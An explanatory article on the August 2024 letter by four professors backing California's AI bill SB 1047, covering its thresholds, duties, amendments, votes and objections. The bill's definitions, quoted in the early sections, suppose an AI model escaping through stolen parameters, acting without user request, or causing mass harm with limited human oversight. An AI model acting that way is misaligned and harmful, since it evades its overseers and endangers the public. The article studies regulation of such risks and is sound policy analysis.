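# The August 2024 letter by Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell calling California's SB 1047 the "bare minimum"

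## What SB 1047 required and what the letter said

On 7 August 2024, professors Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell wrote to the leaders of California's state government in support of Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had written the bill to put safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" and "remarkably light-touch". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

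Three of the four signatories are computer scientists. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Hinton, emeritus at the University of Toronto and formerly at Google, have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Journalists often call them and Yann LeCun the "godfathers of AI". LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed the bill. Russell teaches at Berkeley, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI there and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Lessig, of Harvard Law School, founded Creative Commons, whose licences let authors share their work freely, and helped found the field of internet law. He brought legal expertise to the letter, much of whose case concerns licensing, liability and the powers of agencies.

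Russell had already signed a March 2023 letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio and Hinton had signed a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

They addressed the letter to Newsom, who could sign or veto the bill; Mike McGuire, president pro tempore of the state Senate; and Robert Rivas, speaker of the Assembly, where a vote was due later that month. They released it exclusively through TIME. Lessig told the magazine by email that no place was better suited than California to take an early lead in regulating AI, because so many of the top firms were there.

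### The models and the harms the bill covered

The professors were writing about the bill as amended on 3 July. A larger set of amendments followed on 15 August, eight days after the letter. Among other things, it replaced the legal standard for developers and abolished a planned regulator. The legislature passed this later version, which kept the bill's structure but changed some thresholds, dates and standards.

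The developers' duties applied only to companies that trained a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer), using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost. The law firm Orrick (2024) quoted the same definition on 19 July, so it was in the text that the professors supported. An earlier definition had relied on the number of operations alone. The news site Transformer reported in *Wiener* that Wiener added the cost condition and explained that he did not want the bill to apply to startups.

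No model at the time reached the bill's computing threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 18 June, *SB 1047* (2024), put the most advanced systems at roughly a tenth of it. The analysis also noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25 operations, ten times lower than California's. From 2027 a state agency would have updated California's computing threshold every year. The $100 million cost threshold could rise with inflation, but otherwise only new legislation could change it.

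The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change what it does. Under the final text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. The July text had the same operations threshold but no dollar threshold. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the $10 million figure among the additions made that day. It was written by Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors.

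Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for its model until someone else's fine-tuning reached nearly a third of the computing power used to train the smallest covered model. The Assembly committee had already doubted that any developer could vouch for a model across such a wide range of fine-tuning. According to a leaked specification, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Yet OpenAI reported that its models began to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The committee's remedy was to let the state revise the thresholds as evidence came in.

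The danger that all this was meant to prevent had a name in the bill, "critical harm", and legislators defined it by its scale:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
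- mass casualties or damage of the same size from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person had done it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Each kind of harm counted only if a covered model, or a version derived from one, had caused or "materially enabled" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

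### The duties, in order

SB 1047 required developers to do most of the work before training a model. A developer had to secure the model against theft, misuse and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. Critics called this a "kill switch". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that a developer could build the capability into the hardware that ran the model, and that downloaded models would contain no such switch.

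The central document was the safety and security protocol, a written plan that the developer had to complete before training. It described how the developer would test whether the model, or versions others might make from it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also stated the conditions for a full shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it, and senior staff were responsible for ensuring that the company did. The final text required developers to publish a redacted version and show the attorney general the full protocol on request. The July text required them to send it to the Frontier Model Division, a regulator that the August amendments removed from the bill.

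The July text required the protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text replaced this with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which means the care a sensible party would take in the circumstances.

After training the model, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to keep test results detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, put safeguards in place, and make sure as far as possible that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law.

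The developer also had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and renew it every year. The final text allowed 30 days after first use or release to submit the statement, so the model could already be on the market when the attorney general received it. From 1 January 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year. The June text was stricter but started later, barring any use or release from 2028 without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor.

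Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. This meant any event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm and involved the theft or escape of a model's trained parameters, a critical failure of its controls, behaviour that no user had requested, or unauthorised use to cause such harm.

The bill's whistleblower protections reached further than its other provisions. A developer could not prevent employees from reporting to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill, and even if nobody had broken a law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks had the same protection. Developers also had to run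 an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it a monthly update.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but only if a later budget funded it.

The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages, a court order or civil penalties. Under the final text, a breach of the safety duties could bring a penalty only if there was actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider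 the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

### From introduction to the final votes

The dates and counts below come from the official bill history, as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
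| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| 2 April to 16 May | Three Senate committees approve it | 9–0, 11–0, 5–0 |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June | The Assembly privacy committee approves it with amendments | 8–0 |
| 2 July | The Assembly judiciary committee approves it with amendments, which enter the text on 3 July | 9–1 |
| 7 August | The Assembly appropriations committee places it on its suspense file; the professors publish their letter | |
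| 15 August | The appropriations committee approves it with the larger amendments | 11–3 |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |

The suspense file is a holding list for bills that would cost the state money, and many bills go no further. It was therefore still uncertain whether SB 1047 would pass the Assembly when the letter appeared.

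Published counts of the last two votes differ. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the Assembly vote as 49–15. The office's next release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave the Senate vote as 29–9. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a vote record that matches the official history on both votes (CalChamber, 2024).

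### The letter's argument

The letter is short, and its claims are not numbered. It argues from five premises that the legislature should pass the bill and the governor should sign it.

1. The risks are probable and serious enough to require precautions. The professors name attacks on critical infrastructure, the development of dangerous weapons and other catastrophic harm. They expect the danger to grow as firms build autonomous agents, systems that can take significant actions without human direction. They grant that the nature and timing of the risks are uncertain, but they see "a real possibility" that some will emerge within years rather than decades. Some investors had dismissed all this as science fiction, and the professors answer with a dilemma. If the harms are fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them; if the harms are real, it would be irresponsible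 to be unprepared. That reply needs no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, though it does assume that the precautions are cheap.

2. Companies' promises are not enough. Developers have "massive incentives" to neglect the precautions they have promised, Bengio and colleagues argue, and Bengio told TIME that firms would not solve these problems alone while racing for market share and profit. The letter compares AI with aircraft and medicines, which industry and government made safe by deliberate effort, and gives Boeing as a case in which looser oversight ended horribly. It adds that AI systems capable of catastrophe face fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. Employees at some frontier companies had described "reckless" development, and for that reason the professors single out the protection of whistleblowers for strong endorsement.

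3. The bill demands very little. Here the professors list what it leaves out. It has no licensing regime, under which nobody could build such models without a government licence, and no agency has to give permission before a company trains or releases one. Companies assess their own risks. They do not face strict liability, which would make them pay for a catastrophe even if they had been careful. The claim is a relative one: the bill is light "relative to the scale of risks". Neither of its best-known phrases was new. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called basic risk assessments "the bare minimum" seven weeks earlier, and Wiener had told reporters that he wanted the bill to be "light touch". The professors add a prediction, that striking out its basic measures would look like an even plainer mistake within a year, once companies had released more capable systems.

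4. The bill will not drive out innovation. Opponents had said that startups would leave the state, and the letter gives five reasons to think otherwise. Training costs above $100 million are beyond all but the largest startups. The big developers have already promised many of the same measures voluntarily. Europe and China have stricter rules. A company cannot escape by moving its headquarters, because the bill applies to every developer that does business in California, and the professors think it absurd to expect large firms to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety tests. Finally, basic checks would strengthen the public confidence that AI companies need. The voluntary commitments thus serve the argument twice: as promises too weak to rely on, and as evidence that the law would add little to what companies had agreed to do.

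5. Congress will not act, so the state must. The professors would prefer federal rules "in a perfect world". But they describe Congress as gridlocked, and they note that the Supreme Court had just ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Without it, agencies would find it harder to stretch old laws over a new technology. President Biden and Governor Newsom had each issued an executive order on AI, which the letter welcomes as a good start, with limits that only legislation could overcome. California had led the country on green energy and consumer privacy, the professors write, and could do so again.

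## Whether the bill was a bare minimum

The letter makes two claims that need different evidence. "Remarkably light-touch" means that the bill would place little burden on developers, and "the bare minimum for effective regulation" means that a weaker law would not be effective. Either claim could be true without the other. An even lighter bill might work as well, and the minimum effective rules can still be heavy, as those for nuclear plants may be. Nearly all the professors' evidence concerns burden, and even on that, opinions differed widely. Commentators called the bill everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024).

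### What the bill left out

Bengio and colleagues rest the claim of lightness on four absences: licensing, permission, outside assessment of risk, and strict liability.

A licensing regime would have let the state refuse or revoke a company's right to build frontier models. Neither the July text nor the final text contained one. The June text had come closer by requiring a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. The July text dropped both the certificate requirement and the accreditation scheme, five weeks before the letter. The professors described the bill in front of them correctly, but a recent concession had made it lighter in this respect.

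SB 1047 did not require developers to get permission for each model, as drug companies must for each medicine. Under the July text, a developer would have sent its safety and security protocol to the Frontier Model Division before training and certified its compliance within 30 days after release. The Division could not withhold approval, and the developer did not have to wait for an answer. The final text removed the Division but otherwise worked the same way. Both versions banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would judge that risk first, and a court might later overrule its judgement.

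Neither version of the bill imposed strict liability, under which even following the best practice known at the time would have been no defence. The July text required "reasonable assurance", defined as something less than "full certainty or practical certainty", and the final text required reasonable care. Liability could still be heavy, since both versions allowed uncapped damages, including punitive damages. Both also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers, and required courts to disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid paying.

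The professors' list of what the bill leaves out is accurate for both versions, though the remaining item, outside assessment of risk, is harder to judge and is discussed below. The list's weakness is that it compares the bill only with heavier kinds of law. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, read the same July text and declined to support it. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) objected to "broad pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could set standards for a protocol and sue for large penalties when a company fell short, even if nobody had come to harm. Anthropic already had a similar policy and called having one a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model, but it did not want a new agency judging the content. Its leaders had spent months drafting their policy, and the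 first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

### Self-assessment and outside checks

Under the bill, the developer would choose the tests, run them and judge the results, rather than having a government laboratory or an independent evaluator test each model and decide whether it was safe. The professors present this as a point in the bill's favour. Bengio (2024) did so again in a Fortune article on 15 August, then wrote in the next paragraph that "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework". Two weeks later, in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) argued that the bill's force came from outside auditors and whistleblowers, who would ensure that the safety protocols companies said they already had were real.

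The positions are compatible if assessing a risk and checking the assessor are separate jobs. Under both versions, an auditor would report on the developer's internal controls and whether it had met its duties. The auditor would not decide whether the model could go on sale, and the developer could ignore the auditor's recommendations. But the two jobs would overlap, because the developer's duties included taking reasonable care, and an auditor could hardly report on that without forming a view of the risk.

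The timing of the audits is a bigger problem for the letter. Under the July text, annual audits would have begun on 1 January 2028, almost three and a half years after the professors wrote. They were warning of catastrophic risks within years and more capable systems within a year. Until 2028, the only outside scrutiny would have come from the Frontier Model Division, which had to review developers' annual certifications, and from employees willing to speak up.

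The final text brought the first audits forward to 1 January 2026. It gave the state until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, so the first year's audits might have followed only "best practices". Lessig was writing about this version, and his argument fits it much better than the version he had endorsed on 7 August. A July 2025 draft of SB 53, the successor bill, delayed audits until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, and had no shutdown duty, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

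### Three companies under the final text

A company that spent $150 million on computing power to train a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations would have all the bill's duties. Before training, it would need security measures, a shutdown capability and a published protocol. Before the model was used, it would have to run tests and put safeguards in place. It would then have to provide a signed statement, undergo yearly audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If it broke these duties and the breach caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could reach $15 million the first time and $45 million after that, plus damages. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported much smaller fines of $50,000 and $100,000, but in the final text those applied to auditors and the operators of computing clusters.

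A second company spends $12 million to fine-tune that model. This is over the $10 million threshold, the only one many summaries mentioned. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out that the fine-tuning also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Whether $12 million would buy that many depends on the price of computing. If the first company's $150 million bought only just over 10^26 operations, then 3 × 10^25 would cost about $45 million. The second company would have bought roughly a quarter of the required operations and would owe nothing as a developer. If the price fell to $40 million per 10^26 operations, $12 million would be enough, and the company would need its own protocol, auditor and signed statement.

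A start-up that spent $2 million would have had no developer duties, whether it fine-tuned the big model or trained a small one, and Calvin stressed that no agency could change the $10 million threshold. The bill required the original developer to guard against harm from "derivatives" of its model, but the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the start-up's fine-tuned version was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a slip, since Calvin presented the threshold as relief for people who fine-tune models and did not suggest that it was meant to relieve the original developer. It matters because the Assembly committee had worried about just such cheap modifications.

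NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups raised a different problem in a letter to Newsom. They wrote that buyers of cloud computing negotiate their own prices and discounts, so the "average market price" on which the thresholds depended might be impossible to establish. This could matter to a company spending close to $100 million, although the final text let the developer make its own reasonable estimate. It would matter little at $150 million and not at all at $2 million.

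### Promises, foreign laws and hairdressers

The professors also defend the bill by arguing that large developers had already promised many of the same measures. Bengio cites commitments made to the White House and at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where, by Anthropic's count, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. These frameworks resembled the bill's protocol but were a weaker precedent for the bill's other requirements. Anthropic wanted to delete the identity checks on cloud customers, allow 15 days for incident reports and narrow the whistleblower protections. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic added that some companies had still adopted no framework, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. The protocol would have been a small extra burden for companies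 that were keeping their promises and a larger one for the others, who were the reason for having a law.

The letter describes SB 1047 as less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China, while NetChoice and its allies told Newsom that some of the bill's mandates went further than the EU's AI Act. Neither side cited a provision. Both may have been right about Europe. The EU's computing threshold was ten times lower, so its rules covered more models, and its fines could rise to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, while California's depended on the computing cost of one model. But the AI Act does not expressly require makers of general-purpose models to keep a shutdown capability or hire an outside auditor every year. The letter's claim about China is easier to defend. Since August 2023 China has required providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion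 to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, which is much closer to state permission than anything in SB 1047.

The letter's comparison of AI with sandwich shops and hairdressers is plausible as a count of the rules written specifically for each. A California hairdresser needs a state licence and a sandwich shop needs a health permit. SB 1047 would not have required AI developers to get permission in advance, so in that respect it would have been less strict than the rules for either trade.

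But the comparison leaves out the general law that already applied to AI companies, and the fact that health inspectors have settled standards for kitchens. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two Democratic members of Congress from California who opposed the bill, wrote to the Assembly speaker on 19 August that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind SB 1047 were "significantly underdeveloped". They concluded that the evidence did not yet justify such a restrictive law (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). Anthropic made a milder version of the point, saying that detailed rules often work in mature industries such as aerospace, but that AI safety was not one. The same objection weakens the letter's comparison with aircraft and medicines. The bill let each company write its own protocol, which reduces the objection's force, but it also let the state sue over what the protocol contained, which increases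 it.

### What the August amendments removed

The professors warned that removing the bill's "basic measures" would be a historic mistake. They did not list these measures, though elsewhere they mentioned safety testing, "common-sense guardrails" and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's amendments of 15 August were the first test of the warning.

The amendments changed the bill's standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. The old standard described a result, a model without unreasonable risk, while the new one describes conduct. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. Lessig called reasonable care the ordinary duty that everyone else bears. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told the AI researcher and author Gary Marcus that AI developers already owed this duty. He said the bill would help by making this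 known, because tort law cannot deter people who do not realise that it applies to them. Marcus reported the conversation shortly after the amendments. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he called the standard "somewhat weak" and expected rich companies to "make mincemeat" of it. If Ramakrishnan was right, the bill's standard of care added little to existing law, and its written protocols mattered more because a court could hold a company to them.

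*The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division.* Under the July text, it would have reviewed certifications every year, published summaries of them along with anonymised reports of safety incidents, and advised the attorney general on possible violations. The amendments moved three of its tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors. They also enlarged the supervising board from five members to nine. No office was left responsible for routinely reading developers' filings. In exchange, developers had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, which even Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed.

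The final text also removed the perjury penalty from the yearly statement that a senior officer would still have to sign. Tech Policy Press described this as replacing criminal penalties with civil ones. That overstates what was left, because most civil penalties in the final text required harm or an imminent threat. Calvin pointed instead to existing law against filing false documents with a public agency.

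The amendments changed when the attorney general could sue before harm occurred. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek a penalty for a breach that had hurt nobody, but could seek an injunction (a court order to act or to stop) only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text required harm or an imminent threat for penalties, but not for injunctions. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted the wider scope for injunctions in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, published in Obsolete, but many accounts of the amendments missed it.

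A less prominent change affected testing. The July text required a developer to specify, before training, which tests it would run and what results would be good enough. The final text required only a testing procedure at that stage, with a detailed record of the tests before release. Anthropic had argued that nobody could sensibly specify every test before a training run that might last months. That is a fair point, but a company that has not set a passing result in advance can more easily persuade itself that its results are good enough.

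Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, recorded opposite complaints about the outcome. Business groups still found the bill vague and too broad. A coalition letter of 23 August, published by the trade association CCIA (2024), objected that "critical harm" covered automated phishing campaigns. The definition covered such campaigns only if they caused mass casualties, $500 million of damage or comparably grave harm. Marcus complained that the bill could now "basically only be used only after something really bad happens". This overstates the bill's limits, because an injunction needed no prior harm and a penalty needed only some injury or damage to property. Anthropic, by contrast, called the attorney general's authority to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach".

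Marcus was closer to the truth about financial penalties. Under the bill, a developer that wrote no protocol but harmed and endangered nobody would have faced a court order and legal costs, but no fine. Even the order was uncertain because, as Calvin noted, California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury. Marcus still wanted the bill signed for its deterrent effect and whistleblower protections.

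The amendments kept the measures that the professors had mentioned (testing, protocols, shutdown, incident reports and whistleblower protections) but weakened their enforcement. The signatories who wrote about the bill that month were not alarmed. In a Fortune article published on the day of the amendments, Bengio hoped for "additional key amendments" to meet industry's concerns, and Lessig defended the amended bill on 30 August. Their responses are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "bare minimum", because if the July text had been the least that could work, a version with weaker enforcement should have been too little. Near its end, the letter also calls the bill "an important and reasonable first step", which fits their responses better.

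### Whether less would have worked

In July, Anthropic had proposed a smaller law, which it called the bill's "safety core", though it accepted that catastrophic risks were likely in the near future and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage them. Developers would have to publish and follow a safety protocol, but they could decide what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a catastrophe was imminent or if a company had no protocol, ignored the one it had or lied about it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

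This relies heavily on companies fearing a lawsuit after the event. Anthropic wrote that sceptical companies could "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher whom Lovely quotes, found that line "jaw-dropping". Sceptical companies most need a push, but the damages after a mass-casualty event could exceed everything such a company owned, so the threat of paying them would deter it less than it should.

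In its second letter, Anthropic placed the amended August bill about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and expected the remaining burdens to be manageable if officials used their powers with restraint. This supports the claim that the bill was light, at least for a well-funded company that already had a protocol. It gives little support to the claim that the bill was a minimum, because Anthropic would have preferred less. The professors argue at length that voluntary promises are not enough, which is a reason to have a law, but they do not explain why the smaller law Anthropic wanted would fail.

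## Objections about risk, innovation, open models and state power

Anthropic had accepted that catastrophic risks were likely and argued only about how to prevent them. Other opponents doubted the risks, feared that the bill would harm California's start-ups and open-weight models, or thought that Congress should regulate the subject. Two of their best-known texts were not replies to the professors. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, published her article on 6 August, and Representative Zoe Lofgren sent her first letter about the bill on 7 August, the same day as the professors' letter.

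### Speculative risks and immature science

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was still at a very early stage (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that no standardised evaluation could yet confirm that a model was capable of a critical harm, so the bill would tie liability to guidance that did not exist. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, but ample evidence of misinformation and discrimination.

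Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren, made much the same case to Newsom on 15 August, before that day's amendments. They said the bill offered "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. Writing about the amended bill on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo said researchers still disagreed over the scope and definitions of AI safety. To stop people making weapons with AI's help, the two members preferred federal controls on the physical tools involved. In a letter of 27 August, NetChoice and seven other groups went furthest, calling the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had ever used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties.

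On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, and Hinton endorsed their letter. LeCun's best-known remark was a response to this later letter. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, he said many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he attributed to inexperience and to wild overestimates of their employers' lead. That may explain some employees' views, but it cannot explain those of Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him.

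The professors thought the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify testing. They cited no studies and relied on their own standing, which is weak support when an equally distinguished colleague disagrees. Wiener (2024) gave Lofgren some evidence on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models, and an expert who had tested one model intensively said such tools had gone "from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good".

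The supporters had the stronger argument about whether the bill neglected other harms from AI. Lessig wrote on 30 August that rejecting the bill because it ignored other risks of AI was like rejecting a wildfire bill because it did not address floods. Wiener had already pointed out that the legislature began the session with more than 50 AI bills, about 30 of them still pending, including several on deepfakes and one on automated decisions.

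Existing models were all too small to fall under the bill, so the lack of past catastrophes was weak evidence about whether larger models would be dangerous.

Lofgren's objection that the science was immature rested partly on a misreading. She wrote that companies would have to "adhere to" voluntary guidance, but the final text only required them to consider it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a detailed draft in July. Wiener added that a legislature that waited for settled standards would never legislate. The amended standard of reasonable care also allowed for ignorance. But the bill could require testing without ensuring that the tests were reliable, so a developer might get a clean result from poor tests and release a dangerous model in good faith.

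The professors argue that if the risks are science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This works for damages, because a company that is sure its model cannot cause a catastrophe gives up almost nothing by agreeing to pay for one. It does not work for the protocol, the tests, the yearly audit and the signed statement, which cost the same even if there is no risk. The argument would have better suited the smaller law that Anthropic proposed in July, because that law relied more on liability after the event.

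None of these authors estimated the cost of compliance, so suppose, for illustration, that it was $5 million a year for all the covered companies combined. Lessig observed that people usually express such risks as probabilities, for example "a 10 percent chance in 10 years", or about 1 per cent a year. At those odds, a harm at the bill's $500 million threshold has an expected cost of about $5 million a year, and the bill would break even only if it prevented every such harm. A $50 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of about $500 million a year, so the bill would break even if it prevented one in a hundred. The case for precaution thus depends on how bad the worst harms could be, which the professors asserted, and on whether the required measures would prevent any of them, which they assumed.

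Few of the companies that the bill would regulate dismissed the risks as "science fiction". Lessig noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill but believed, or said they believed, that their most powerful models might pose such risks fairly soon.

### Start-ups and the threat to leave

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm whose funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, made a detailed case for start-ups in a letter to Wiener on 2 August about the July text of the bill. The firm said that many AI start-ups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill's threshold was the cost of the computing power for a single model, which can be far less than a company has raised. Wiener overstated the opposite case when he told Lofgren on 11 August that the bill did not apply to start-ups at all. The professors had made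 an exception for the largest start-ups.

Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that the thresholds would catch more start-ups as computing improved. It pointed to the American export controls of the 1990s on "supercomputers", which would cover today's smartphones. Those controls were based only on operations, whereas SB 1047 also had a cost condition for newly trained models, so cheaper computing would have let a start-up train a larger model without coming under the bill. The prediction was sounder for fine-tuning, because the July text set no cost condition for it and smaller companies would have become able to afford 3 × 10^25 operations. The $10 million threshold added on 15 August largely fixed this problem.

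Two of the firm's other arguments misapplied the bill's definitions. The firm cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign that the bill would soon reach many start-ups. Those models had used that much computing in their original training, but the threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model. No covered models existed yet. The firm also warned that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". Under the final text, smaller modifications did not make anyone a developer, and the main duties fell only on developers.

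The bill's indirect effects are harder to dismiss. A start-up that built its product on another company's covered model would have had no duties under the bill, but it could have lost access to that model if a court ordered a shutdown. Lofgren and Eshoo argued on 19 August that a law that regulated only a few large firms gave those firms a chance to shape the rules in their favour. They wanted a way for small firms to comply safely with the same requirements.

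Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, worried about the bill's effect on universities. She pointed out that academic models were below the threshold at the time, but that more public investment in research could push them above it. This concern holds for a private university such as Stanford, but a public one such as Berkeley might not have been covered, because the final text defined the "person" who could be a developer as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation.

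Opponents also expected companies to leave California. Lovely (2024) reported in The Nation on 15 August that LeCun had asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". The professors replied that moving would be pointless because the bill applied to every developer "doing business in California", and Wiener told Lofgren the same. But Andreessen Horowitz had already complained that the July text contained no such condition, and the definitions in the California Legislature's final text don't include one either, since they define a developer by what it trains, regardless of where.

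Read literally, the bill covered companies in Texas as well as San Francisco, which supports the professors' conclusion that no company could escape it by moving. The lack of a geographic limit also gave opponents a legal argument. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, and Andreessen Horowitz argued both that companies could avoid the bill by leaving and that it unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), a case the firm cited, the Supreme Court had let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even those raised in other states. A clause limiting SB 1047 to models offered in California would have put it closer to that precedent.

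Lofgren had a more modest fear, that companies would stay in California but keep some of their models out of the state. She cited Meta's decision in July not to release advanced multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text, in Europe. The professors did not answer this, having ruled out only a complete withdrawal from California. Withholding a model from one American state is harder than withholding it from Europe, and Lofgren and Eshoo noted that a model released openly in another state would reach Californians through the internet. Wiener recalled that people had also wrongly predicted an exodus over California's data privacy law. The evidence for large-scale departures was thin, but companies could still delay or withhold products.

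### Open-weight models

Li wrote that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch" and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete. She expected the damage to be worst in universities, where students learn by studying open-weight models. Lofgren made the same point about entrepreneurs the next day. She added that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse of it, and that developers would therefore stop releasing open models.

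Bengio answered Li in Fortune on 15 August. He welcomed the shutdown duty because it covered only models under the developer's control, a limit designed to let open-source developers comply. Both had interests or connections relevant to the debate. According to TIME, Li's new $1 billion start-up had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz, which had set up a website urging people to write to the legislature against the bill. Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's article, according to a note below it.

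Wiener had tried to exempt open models from the duty as early as June. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes an amendment that excluded models available under a licence that the owner did not grant case by case. The July wording was less clear. According to Andreessen Horowitz, the duty applied to every covered model, and the words "controlled by a developer" limited it only for derivatives. Wiener nevertheless told Lofgren that "the bill is clear" on this point. His reading was defensible if the July text, like the final one, counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, but readers had to combine two definitions to reach it.

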